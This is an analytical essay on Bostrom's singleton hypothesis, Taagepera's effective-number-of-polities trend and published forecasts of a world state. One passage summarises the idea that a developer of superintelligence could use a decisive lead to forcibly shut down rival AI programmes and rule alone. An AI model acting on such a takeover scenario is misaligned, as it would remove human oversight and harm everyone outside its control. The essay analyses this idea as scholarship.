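# The singleton hypothesis and the historical trend toward larger political units

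## What a singleton is

The singleton hypothesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will one day come under a single highest authority. Bostrom believes it partly because hundreds of thousands of independent bands and villages have given way to about two hundred states over several thousand years. If the number keeps falling, it will eventually reach one. How persuasive this argument is depends on what counts as reaching one, which Bostrom defines more broadly than most people expect.

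### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must at least be able to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and to "exert effective control over major features of its domain", which for Bostrom include taxation and the allocation of territory. Because these are abilities, an agency that could set taxes everywhere but leaves the job to local governments still qualifies, but a world assembly that can't enforce any of its laws doesn't.

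The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine whose plans nothing else could thwart and whose existence nothing else could threaten, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom treats the values and the people who hold them as together forming an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor one another easily enough, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals.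 *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already included a stable alliance of leading powers as another example.

According to Bostrom, these arrangements can all solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but anyone who held back alone would be at a disadvantage. Daily life could differ from one arrangement to another. A singleton could contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent singleton might limit itself to guaranteeing security, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

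In *Singleton the risks and benefits of one world governments*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter doubted that a singleton would be any good at this, because a world government would have all the internal problems that governments have now. That seems fair as a remark about world governments, but one too divided to hold its own provinces to a common policy would lack the second of Bostrom's powers and so would not be a singleton.

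### Polities, sovereignty and anarchy

In the historical argument, a polity is any independent political unit. Seshat, a databank of past societies, applies the term to everything from single villages to empires, whether or not they are centralised.

Anthropologists often sort polities into four levels, a scheme from Elman Service. McDowell describes it, with typical sizes, in *Political Anthropology*. A band is a few families, usually foragers and rarely more than a hundred people, with no formal leader. A tribe links several such groups or villages, with up to about 5,000 people in total, and its headmen rely on persuasion because they have no power to command. A chiefdom has a formal office of chief, usually hereditary. A state has a central government with a bureaucracy, formal laws and a standing army.

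*A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) defined a state as a political unit whose government rules many communities and can tax them, draft their members for work or war, and make and enforce laws. Carneiro thought the only change in kind came when villages first lost their autonomy to a larger unit, and that all later growth, including the growth of empires, was a change of degree. If he was right, a world state would differ from earlier states only in degree.

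This progression from band to state describes, at best, the whole population of polities over millennia, and few individual polities went through it. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, followed a sample of political communities through the Seshat data and found that, at every level, they were at least as likely to fall to a lower level or vanish as to stay at the same level or rise. Heldring also found no correlation between a community's political complexity and its size. The number of polities could still have fallen over a long period, because a few successful ones can absorb the remains of the many that fail.

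The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Internal sovereignty is supremacy over everyone inside the borders, and external sovereignty is freedom from interference by anyone outside them. A world of externally sovereign states is by definition anarchic, which in international relations means only that no authority stands above the states. They can still trade, sign treaties and keep the peace for decades.

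A sovereign has a recognised right to rule, but a singleton in Bostrom's sense needs only the power to do so, and could be a tyranny that all its subjects regard as illegitimate.

### Near misses and hard cases

The concept closest to the singleton is the world state. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory, and a world state would hold that monopoly over the whole globe. Most versions of the world state would be singletons. The political scientist Alexander Wendt's version, in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), is a borderline case. It would move only decisions about organised violence to the world level. Today's countries could keep control of taxation, education and culture, and could even keep their own armies. If the centre could not intervene in taxes or borders even in an emergency, this would be a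 world state but not a singleton. The legal scholar Richard Falk set a higher minimum for world government, which comes much nearer to a singleton. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), it requires compulsory settlement of all disputes, general disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with enforcement behind it, and some centralised leadership.

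An empire that unites one region falls well short of being a singleton. The Incas brought all of Peru under one government, which Carneiro describes as the end point of a long series of conquests of one valley by another. They had no equal in that region, but independent peoples lived beyond their frontiers. The empire also faced both internal and external threats, which a singleton must be able to prevent. Atahualpa had only just defeated his brother and rival Huascar when the Spaniards arrived.

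The strongest state in a world of sovereign states is not a singleton either. Political scientists call a system unipolar when one state is far more powerful than any other but does not rule them. That state may be able to defeat any single rival, but it does not collect other states' taxes or draw their borders, and they could still catch up or combine against it. If its lead grew until it could permanently prevent this, it would have what writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage. If it then used that advantage to keep its rivals down and control their affairs, the world would have a singleton, even if every state kept its seat at the United Nations.

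Confederations are harder to classify because some bind their members more firmly than others. A confederation becomes a singleton when its members can no longer leave or disobey. Thomas Hobbes thought leagues between states lawful, and profitable "for the time they last". Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would seek no power like that of a state. In both schemes, each member remains the final judge of its own case. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan of 1713, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, was much stricter. The princes of Europe would join a perpetual and irrevocable alliance, a congress would settle their disputes, and all members would make war together on any prince who defied it. If such an alliance covered the whole world and held, it would be the stable alliance on Bostrom's list.

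By that test the UN Security Council clearly fails, although on paper it looks like a supreme authority over war. The UN Charter prohibits attacks on a state's independence and territory, and the Council can authorise force. Wendt sees this as the beginning of collective control over violence, since great powers sought UN approval for the Gulf War and for the interventions in Bosnia and Libya. He names Kosovo and Iraq as exceptions, and the Council could not stop those wars. It has no army of its own and levies no taxes, and any of its five permanent members can veto its resolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Charter also sharply restricts intervention in states.

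Bostrom denies that an Earth government with complete control of the planet would be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided that they were too far apart to affect one another. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton if a colony on Mars declared independence, even if it lost none of its power on Earth. In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom treats preventing such breakaways as a technical problem. The singleton could send out only colonists designed to want to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants, and it could delay wide colonisation until it knew how to do this.

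### The hypothesis and its four supports

Bostrom's hypothesis is that "Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton." He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not."

This claim is weaker than it may sound. "Eventually" sets no date, and "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes machines and remote descendants as well as human beings, so the hypothesis could come true long after the last nation state has disappeared. "More likely than not" commits Bostrom only to a probability above one half, and someone who put it at 40 per cent would still think a singleton fairly likely.

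Bostrom also does not recommend a singleton. He writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that if one goes bad, there is no better-run society left to copy or flee to. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast but is more openly fearful. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls world government "pretty likely eventually" and worries that it might rot or forbid colonising the universe.

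Bostrom offers four lines of support, which he does not number and which rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

Bostrom begins with the historical trend, which he traces from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations and regional alliances, and then extrapolates. Everything up to the nation state is a polity, but the later items are arrangements among polities that keep their sovereignty. The trend has therefore continued past the state only if we count any form of cooperation; if we count only polities, it has so far stopped there. The argument needs some reason to think that growing cooperation among states will lead to larger polities.

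The need for coordination could also lead to a singleton. If people come to see that only a singleton can prevent certain disasters, support for one could grow gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The weak step is assuming that the need for a singleton will lead people to create one, since people often fail to create institutions that would benefit them all. Bostrom also allows that "enlightened resistance" might prevent a singleton if its drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits.

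A singleton could arise from a decisive technological lead, without a historical trend or anyone's consent. An agency that broke through first in artificial intelligence, or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision), could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. Recent writing on AI repeats this idea almost unchanged. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bostrom's definition and describes a developer of superintelligence forcibly shutting down every rival programme. The number of independent powers could then fall from two hundred to one in a single step, largely regardless of the political trend of the previous five thousand years.

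The remaining argument for the hypothesis is that a singleton might be permanent, because surveillance and other security technologies could let it suppress internal challenges forever. If so, a singleton would have to form only once, and even a small chance of that in each century would accumulate over time. Permanence alone, however, gives no reason to expect that one will form.

The four arguments are separate, so refuting one does not refute the others. For example, showing that the historical trend ended in 1945 would not refute the argument from a technological lead.

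### Whether anything could refute it

An obvious objection is that the concept is so broad, and the prediction so open-ended, that the hypothesis can hardly turn out wrong. Later writers have broadened the concept further. An entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". *Singleton*, a LessWrong wiki page by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and others, adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy it on coming to power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the word to a single global project for building advanced AI, with authority to prevent competitors, which is much less than control over taxation and territory. Because so many arrangements would count, a believer can respond to every century without a singleton by saying that it is too soon to expect one, and can treat every strong international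 norm as the beginning of one.

The singleton hypothesis is a claim about what happens eventually, so no finite stretch of history can strictly refute it unless intelligent life from Earth dies out before forming a singleton. If independent settlements spread through space faster than any authority could follow, that would come close to a refutation.

The hypothesis can still become less probable without being refuted, though. An observation supports it if we would expect that observation more in a world on its way to a singleton than in one that is not. It would be strong evidence in favour if a great power badly wanted to go to war and could have ignored a binding ruling against it, but obeyed. So would an international body that taxed people over their governments' objections, or a union that successfully prevented a member state from leaving. Evidence against the hypothesis would include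 a sustained rise in the number of sovereign states, the voluntary break-up of large unions, and technologies that make it easier to hide or defend oneself than to control others. Bostrom suggests, for example, that wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control.

A more serious problem with the concept's breadth is that evidence for one form of singleton is not automatically evidence for the others. The growth of political units from villages to states is relevant to the prospects of a world government, but it has almost no bearing on whether a moral code will enforce itself worldwide or whether one machine will outstrip every rival.

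## How political units have grown, and how the growth is measured

The claim that hundreds of thousands of bands and villages have given way to about two hundred states relies on a very rough estimate of the earlier number. Today's count is reliable, give or take a few disputed cases, but nobody counted villages in 1000 BC, so the size of the fall depends on guesses about people who left no records.

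### Counts of independent units

In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them villages, compared with 193 in 2005. In 1978, he had estimated that the number rose from fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. The political scientist Taagepera reports the 1978 figures in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997).

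In both versions the number of polities rose for thousands of years before it fell. It rose because the population was growing and villages split in two when they reached a certain size. The number peaked well over a thousand years after the first states appeared. Villages kept splitting after that, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones formed.

Taagepera estimates the number of political units around 3200 BC from population and land area. About 14 million people then lived on some 133 million square kilometres of land, excluding Antarctica. He assumes that a typical family, band or village controlled 100 square kilometres, a square that a person could cross on foot in two hours. That gives 1.3 million units of about ten people each. If each group had a hundred people and 1,000 square kilometres, there would have been about 130,000 units, though he thinks groups that large are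 unlikely. Seshat's *Polity Territory* estimates the territory of an Egyptian village around 3800 BC at 5 to 20 square kilometres, based on how much land a village could have used.

*More People and Yet Fewer States*, the opening chapter of Taagepera and Nemčok's 2024 book, gives a much lower starting figure of "tens of thousands" of tribes and states five thousand years ago. Published starting figures therefore range from tens of thousands to a million. Even 10,000 would mean a fifty-fold fall, so the number of political units has clearly dropped, but the estimates vary too much to support an argument that depends on the exact size of the drop.

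### The effective number of polities

A simple count also gives Nauru the same weight as China. Taagepera's alternative is the effective number of polities, a measure that political scientists already used for party systems. It is the square of the total area divided by the sum of the squared areas of the individual polities:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Suppose four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land. The sum of the squares of these shares is 2,025 + 841 + 441 + 25 = 3,332. The square of the total is 10,000, so N = 10,000 / 3,332 = 3.00. This world is as concentrated as one with three equal polities. Four equal polities would give N = 4, and a single world state N = 1.

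Different distributions of power can have the same N. Taagepera points out that shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 per cent also give 3.00, although one polity holds more than half of the total. This limits N's usefulness for the singleton hypothesis, because a low N does not show whether one power is much larger than the rest.

Small polities hardly affect N, which is a great practical advantage because most of them have left no record. In the 1920s the British empire covered about 35 million square kilometres, the Soviet Union 22 million, France and its colonies 11.5 million and the United States nearly 10 million. Those four alone bring N down to about 9.2, and Taagepera's figure for 1925, with the other large polities included, is 9.

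In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) measured the areas of empires by tracing their borders in historical atlases with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an irregular outline. He expected errors of about 10 per cent. He counted a territory as part of an empire from when it began to pay tribute without interruption until its growing autonomy first became noticeable. In doubtful cases he followed the consensus of the atlases. He knew that area is a poor stand-in for power, but thought that any figure for the power of a past empire would be "pure guessing".

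Over five thousand years, N by area falls from perhaps a million to 24. The best-fitting curve in the 1997 paper is

N = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD and BC years are negative. On this curve N falls by about 17 per cent a century and halves every 365 years. The curve accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the data (r² = 0.90), which sounds tighter than it is. Actual values stray from it by up to a factor of ten in either direction, so in 1995 anything from about 3 to about 290 would have been within the usual range.

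N rose between 1925 and 1995, but this was a return towards the long-run curve, not a reversal of the trend. In 1925 N stood at 9, its lowest value ever, while the curve gives 33.5, so the world was nearly four times as concentrated as the trend implied. N then rose to 19 by 1990 and to 24 by 1995, after the Soviet Union broke up. The curve gives 29.4 for 1995, so N was still about a fifth below it. The end of the colonial empires had brought the world closer to the trend. Taagepera also estimated that N would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet regained independence and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region.

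Newer figures have not changed this picture much. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, still find an exponential decline in the number of states over five thousand years. They also stress that the number and size of states have often changed drastically within a single century, so the near future is "wide open" even if the trend continues.

### People instead of land

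Land area is only an indirect measure of how much of humanity lives under one authority. Taagepera repeated the exercise with populations, using much less reliable estimates, and got N = 31e^(−0.0008t), with a weaker fit (r² = 0.68).

He had predicted a link between the two curves. Large polities usually include the most crowded land, so N by population should be lower than N by area, but it can never be lower than 1. Lacking other information, he estimated it as the geometric mean of these two limits, which is the square root of N by area. The fitted curves come close to this, since the square root of 1,300 is 36 and the population equation has 31. Taagepera and Nemčok now call it a square root law, though it began as a guess at a midpoint and nobody has derived it from how states behave.

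Recent figures do not fit this pattern. In 1995 the actual N by population was 15, compared with 4.9 for the square root of N by area and about 6.3 on the population curve. Measured by population, the world was more than twice as fragmented as the trend implied.

The longer record does not support the trend any better. N by population fell to about 5 by around AD 100 and has been roughly flat since, with a similar low after 1800 and a rise during the twentieth century. Scheidel (2009), in *Rome and China*, estimates that up to half of humanity lived in the Roman and Han empires two thousand years ago. Today the two most populous states, India and China, hold about 35 per cent. China's shrinking share of the world's population contributed heavily to the twentieth-century rise in N. Its territory held 37 per cent of the world's people in 1800 and only 21 per cent in 1995.

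A constant rate of decline poorly describes a series that fell for three thousand years and then stayed level for nineteen hundred. The 2024 area curve also reaches N = 1 about 1,300 years before the population curve, which makes no sense for an actual world state, since a government that held all the land would also hold all the people. If the singleton hypothesis is about who governs whom, the population series is more relevant than the area series, and it gives the hypothesis little support after Roman times.

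### Jumps, sweeps and collapses

The area of the largest polity grew in bursts. Taagepera finds no evidence that any polity before about 3000 BC was larger than 10,000 square kilometres, the size of the largest Egyptian district. The kingdoms of Upper and Lower Egypt suddenly raised that maximum about tenfold, and their union raised it to 250,000. For more than two thousand years afterwards, the largest polity was usually Egyptian, and no polity exceeded 1.1 million square kilometres.

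The next jump came between about 650 and 500 BC. Achaemenid Persia reached 5.5 million square kilometres, and the world's largest polity has covered at least 2.3 million ever since. N by area, which had always been at least 8,000 before this jump, has stayed at or below 1,300 since. Taagepera attributes the change to rulers learning to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes.

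He is less sure of a jump around AD 1600. N fell no more sharply between the Mongol and British empires than it had between the Islamic caliphate and the Mongols, and the population figures show no jump at all. He suggests that faster communication caused the change, but *Empires in Disguise*, in the London Review of Books, objects that the telegraph came only in the 1830s. The 2024 book *More People, Fewer States* starts its last group of empires in 1800. The better evidence for a new period is that the world now fragments very little when empires fall. Earlier collapses sent N back up towards 1,000, but since 1800 it has stayed below 30, partly because former colonies such as Canada, Brazil and Australia are larger than Rome or Han China was.

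Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, describe the same history as a cycle with occasional breaks. In any group of interacting polities, large ones rise and fall, so the size of the largest polity moves between a usual high and a usual low. Now and then one polity grows to about twice the old high. They call this an upward sweep if the new size becomes normal and a surge if it does not last. In a collapse, the size of the largest polity falls well below the usual low, sometimes for a long time.

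They count five upward sweeps in the network of states that spread out from Mesopotamia and Egypt: the Akkadian and Egyptian, the West Asian and Mediterranean (which included Persia), the Islamic, the Mongol and the modern European. By their definition, the Islamic and Mongol expansions look more like surges. The caliphate covered 11 million square kilometres in 750, but by 900 no polity had much more than 3 million. The Mongols held 24 million in 1309, and by 1400 the largest polity was below 5 million. Without those two, the list is fairly close to Taagepera's three jumps.

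Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2007), in *Global State Formation In World Historical Perspective*, add that most sweeps before modern times happened when a state on the edge of an old centre conquered that centre. In modern times the leading powers (the Dutch, then the British, then the Americans) have instead fought challengers, such as Napoleonic France, that might have united the core of the system by force. The European empires grew overseas while Europe itself stayed divided.

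Larger polities have not lasted longer. Taagepera measured a polity's life as the time it spent above half of its maximum stable size. Among 78 large polities whose lives had ended by this measure, the median was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia, and only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. Those that grew slowly tended to last a little longer, but the link is weak. The long-run growth in size therefore comes from a succession of larger polities, which have typically lasted about as long as earlier ones.

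Many of the records also came from easily acquired, sparsely populated land. Sargon of Akkad gained nominal control of the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria, the Mongols held the steppe, and the British empire owed much of its size to Australian desert and Canadian tundra. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations*, suggest that such expansion may not have been worthwhile, because from 3000 BC to AD 500 the most populous states stayed at 5 to 10 people per square kilometre while the world as a whole grew denser. States have now claimed nearly all the empty land outside Antarctica, so any new record would have to come from conquest or merger. Gleditsch, in a short notice of the 2024 book, observes that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since 1945.

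### How far to trust the data

Atlas maps show solid blocks of colour where real control was often patchy. In Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), the historian Sean Manning gives the example of the Median empire, which Taagepera lists at 3 million square kilometres in 600 BC. Manning writes that by the 1990s most specialists had decided no such empire existed, and that we know for sure only that the Medes held an area in the Zagros mountains and could bully some neighbours. He also added up the areas of the modern countries that Persia once ruled and got 6.9 million square kilometres, a quarter more than Taagepera's figure. Such figures depend heavily on whether one counts deserts that no official ever visited. In a follow-up, Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, Manning found that large changes had been proposed to about eleven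 of Taagepera's areas, many of them by around half. Some of these changes came from later lists that did not say which atlases they followed.

Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025), in *Cliopatria*, offer the best check so far. They built an open dataset of more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BC to AD 2024, drawing on regional histories as well as world atlases, and repeated Taagepera's 1978 measurements. They report "no essential difference" in the growth of the largest polities. They also confirm, with nearly 700 polities, that the larger ones did not last longer. Peak areas in the two sets, in millions of square kilometres, compare as follows:

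| Empire | Taagepera | Bennett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Islamic caliphate | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Mongol | 24 | 28.0 |
| Spanish | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Qing China | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Russian | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| British | 35.5 | 36.8 |

None of the gaps exceeds a fifth. The two sets can share the same mistakes, though, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bennett and colleagues still list a Median kingdom of 2.2 million square kilometres, and their table of the largest empires treats the Sumerian city-states as one entity. They warn that borders become less certain the further back one goes. For example, three datasets disagree widely on how far the Avars, a people centred on Hungary and Romania around AD 600, extended into Ukraine and Poland. Their data also cannot test the early village counts, because almost every polity smaller than 5,000 square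 kilometres is left out.

Errors of this size are too small to produce the trend in area, though. If a single empire dominates the calculation and its true area is a quarter larger than the map shows, N drops by at most 36 per cent. The full decline in N, from perhaps a million to 24, is roughly forty-thousand-fold. Deleting the Median empire only moves the second jump from about 600 BC to about 550 BC, when Persia already had over 3 million square kilometres. If the maps overstate ancient rulers' control, the ancient world was more fragmented than Taagepera's figures show, and the real decline in N has been steeper.

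The objection about separate regions is more serious. Taagepera treats all dry land as one system from 3000 BC onwards, so bands in Australia count alongside Egypt. He argues that influences did travel, if slowly (light cavalry changed the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC and in China about 400 years later), and that the good fit of the curve justifies the assumption. But the fit doesn't justify it, because the worldwide N would have fallen just as smoothly if several isolated regions had each consolidated independently. IROWS's *Empire/State Size Data*, from a research institute at the University of California, Riverside, avoids the problem by sorting 108 empires into six networks, including Egyptian, East Asian and South Asian ones.

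Not every region has followed the world trend. Rome ruled the whole Mediterranean coast in AD 100, but more than twenty states share it today. Part of the worldwide fall in the number of political units (N) also came from joining regions that had little or no contact before, as when Britain took Australia, and this cannot happen again on Earth.

Another objection is that early societies did not move through a fixed sequence of stages from band to state, and Heldring's findings support this for individual polities. Carneiro himself describes the early large units as loosely held together. Around 1560, a lesser chiefdom under Coosa, in what is now the US state of Georgia, stopped paying tribute, and the paramount chief asked visiting Spaniards to help force it back under his control. But the trend in area requires only that large polities hold a greater share of the land than they used to.

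The ladder objection is stronger against the starting figures. People without fixed territories or stable groups cannot be counted as separate units, and Taagepera assumes that small polities, some no bigger than a family, filled the blank parts of the map. If a cautious reader discards all figures from before 650 BC for that reason, N by area still falls from above 8,000 to 24, a decline far too large for bad maps to explain. N by population, however, has shown no lasting decline since about AD 100.

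## Forecasts of when a world state would arrive

If the effective number of polities, N, kept falling at its average rate of the past five thousand years, a simple calculation would give the year it reaches one. Several scholars have published such dates, ranging from about 2200 to about 5300. Much of the spread comes from what they measured and which curve they fitted to the data.

### The published dates

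Taagepera credits the sociologist Hornell Hart with the first curve of this kind. In 1931 and again in 1945, Hart suggested that the areas of record-breaking land empires followed a logistic curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then slows near a ceiling. Such a curve never reaches its ceiling, so it gives no date for a state that covers the whole world.

Most later forecasters chose curves that eventually reach a world state. Louis Marano (1973) assumed that the area of the largest empire would grow at a constant percentage rate until it covered all dry land. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll (1967) studied historical empires and estimated when the chance of a world state would reach one half. Carneiro (1978) projected the number of independent units without weighting them by size. His essay, reprinted in his *The Concise Evolutionary Essays*, treats political expansion as competitive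 exclusion, the ecological principle that two species living off the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely.

Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, fitted a quadratic curve to coded data on political integration, rather than to the area or number of political units. The data covered 289 archaeological cases over 12,000 years. Their subtitle calls the exercise "archaeomancy", or divination by archaeology, and they concede that it may have problems of method and theory.

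The most recent forecast combines four curves. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) extended the largest state's share of the world's land and the most populous state's share of its people until each reached 100 per cent. They then combined these dates with their *N*-based dates. Gleditsch gives the combined result as the year 4616, which is far more precise than the data allow.

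| Forecast | Measure and curve | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Hart, 1931 and 1945 | Area of record land empires, logistic | No date |
| Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of largest empire, exponential | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1978 | Area of three largest empires, logistic | Well after 3000 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | N by area, exponential | 3800 |
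| | N by population, exponential | 4300 |
| | Both together | About 4000 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration, quadratic | By 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | N by area, exponential | 3700 |
| | N by population, exponential | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest share of land, exponential | 4400 |
| | Largest share of people, exponential | 5300 |
| | All four together | 4600 |

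### Working out a date

The 1997 area curve is N = 1300e^(−0.0019t). To find the year t in which it reaches a single polity, set N equal to 1:

1300e^(−0.0019t) = 1

0.0019t = ln 1300 = 7.17

t = 7.17 / 0.0019 = 3774

Taagepera rounds this to 3800 and treats it as the year in which the chance of a world state reaches 50 per cent. The population curve, N = 31e^(−0.0008t), gives 4292 by the same calculation. Since the two dates should coincide, he also looked for a pair of curves that meet at N = 1. They meet there in 3982 if the slopes are 0.0018 and 0.0009 and the population constant is raised from 31 to 36.

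That adjustment hardly changes how the lines look on his graph, but it makes the area date two centuries later and the population date three centuries earlier. The population date is also sensitive to rounding. The published slope of 0.0008 could be rounded from anything between 0.00075, which gives a date of about 4580, and 0.00085, which gives about 4040.

The forecast also depends on a guess about the size of prehistoric hunting groups. If N fell at a constant rate from 1.3 million in 3200 BC, Taagepera's estimate for a world of ten-person groups, to 24 in 1995, it would reach one in about 3510. If the groups were ten times as large, N would have started at 130,000 and would reach one in about 3915, roughly four centuries later.

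Changing the type of curve has a much larger effect. In his 1978 paper, Taagepera found that an exponential curve through the peak sizes of empires between 3000 BC and AD 100 would pass 100 per cent of the Earth's land by 2200. A logistic curve fitted to the combined peaks of the three largest empires gave those three only 75 per cent of the land by 3000, and a single state would come later still. Forecasts from Carneiro's counts are just as sensitive to the choice of curve. If the number of political units fell by a steady percentage from his 600,000 in 1000 BC to the 193 of 2005, and continued at that rate, it would not reach one until about 3970. To reach one by 2300, it would have to fall nearly seven times as fast after 2005 as it had on average before.

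*One World Government by 2150*, a tongue-in-cheek online post, also gets an early date but uses a different measure. It plots record-breaking elections since ancient Athens and Rome and extrapolates, in its own words, "with unreasonable confidence".

### The earliest plausible date

Taagepera's estimate of how early a world state could come is more useful than his central dates. N never differed from the curve by more than a factor of ten, so he drew a lower envelope at one tenth of the curve's height. This envelope, 130e^(−0.0019t), reaches one in about 2560, which he rounds to 2600. Even a brief world state before then would require a larger departure from the trend than any in five thousand years. By the same reasoning, two equal powers could briefly divide the world as early as about 2200, though the chance of this reaches one half only around 3400.

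The envelope is generous by the standards of the past thousand years. At their peaks, the Mongol and British empires each brought N down to a little over a quarter of the curve's value. An empire that brought N down to the same fraction of the curve would not unite the world until around 3080. Taagepera and Nemčok now call a world state highly unlikely much before 3000, and they advise both those who fear that the United Nations is becoming a world government and those who hope for it not to expect one soon.

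This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a world state soon because of the trend. Wendt's guess of about a century, for example, needs some other argument. But the envelope describes only what conquerors and administrators managed with the means they had, so it cannot rule out an early singleton created by a technological lead.

### How the forecasts have fared

Naroll's forecast has held up worst. He assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, but since 1991 the largest state has been Russia, which is about a quarter smaller. Naroll saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up. Taagepera remarks that someone could have said the same of the British empire seventy years before Naroll wrote.

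Taagepera's own 1978 paper did a little better. Because the largest empires were large relative to his logistic curve, he thought the Soviet Union, Canada and China were somewhat more likely to break up in the near future than new, larger states were to form. But he added that the individual growth curves of Russia, Canada and China suggested stability. The Soviet Union did break up, but his remark hardly counts as a prediction, and in 1997 he wrote that no approach had clearly foreseen the breakup.

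Carneiro became less definite about the date. In a 2005 interview, he still called the trend towards a world state "irresistible", but said that if one came, it would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". In 1978 he had given a date of 2300, which is at the early end of that range.

The later forecasts are almost impossible to check within a lifetime. On the 1997 area curve, N should fall by only 1.7 between 1995 and 2026, from 29.4 to 27.7, whereas the break-up of the Soviet Union alone raised it by about five. We can, however, check how much the forecasts change when they are updated. Between 1997 and 2024, Taagepera's area-based date moved only from 3800 to 3700, but his population-based date moved from 4300 to 5000.

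The early dates are easier to test because they require rapid change. For N to fall from 24 in 1995 to one in 2200, it would have to halve about every 45 years, eight times as fast as on the long-run curve. No large state has grown much since 1945, so N is not falling that fast.

### Two replies from anthropologists

The 2004 issue of *Cross-Cultural Research* that published the archaeological forecast also carried responses to the wider effort to forecast a world state. The anthropologist Robert Graber proposed basing forecasts on population pressure instead of the passage of time, using a model he had set out in 1995. Widdowson explains in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution* that societies in this model respond to population growth by splitting and spreading out while there is empty land. Once the land is full, they merge, and any proportional rise in population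 density brings an equal proportional fall in the number of societies.

The model would not give a calendar date for a world state, because it has polities merging only as the world's population grows. If doubling the population halves the number of polities, going from about two hundred states to one would take two hundred times today's population, or more than 1.5 trillion people.

Unlike the fitted curves, Graber's model includes a cause, but it fits the twentieth century badly. The world's population almost quadrupled when states had already claimed nearly all the land, so under the model the number of states should have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level, but it rose. In *Is Political Evolution Over*, Graber (2015) acknowledges that greater population pressure and much war produced only a modest increase in the average nation's population, and considers whether voluntary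 federation took the place of conquest.

Paul Roscoe, also an anthropologist, thought forecasting worthwhile and expected the world to become more integrated, but he doubted that forecasters had settled what they were forecasting. Their results depend on what they count as a polity and what they mean by unification. Because power can rest on different kinds of resources, he thought there were probably different types of global unification rather than a single one. In Taagepera's figures for 1975, for example, N was 21 by area and 14 by population, but only 10 by gross national product. Wealth was thus about twice as concentrated as land, so a forecast based on wealth would have started much closer to unification.

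### Why a good fit is not a forecast

The close fit of the area curve is much weaker evidence that the decline will continue than it appears, because the data points are not independent. The empires that determine N in one century often survived from the century before, so a hundred measurements provide fewer than a hundred separate tests. Most of the permanent change came in two or three jumps. Almost any smooth downward curve will fit a series that starts near a million and ends at 24.

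The curve also continues past a world state. At a constant percentage decline, N reaches one in 3774 and one half in about 4140, but there cannot be half a polity. The decline must therefore slow or stop at some point, and the data cannot show whether that would happen at one polity, at five or at the present two dozen.

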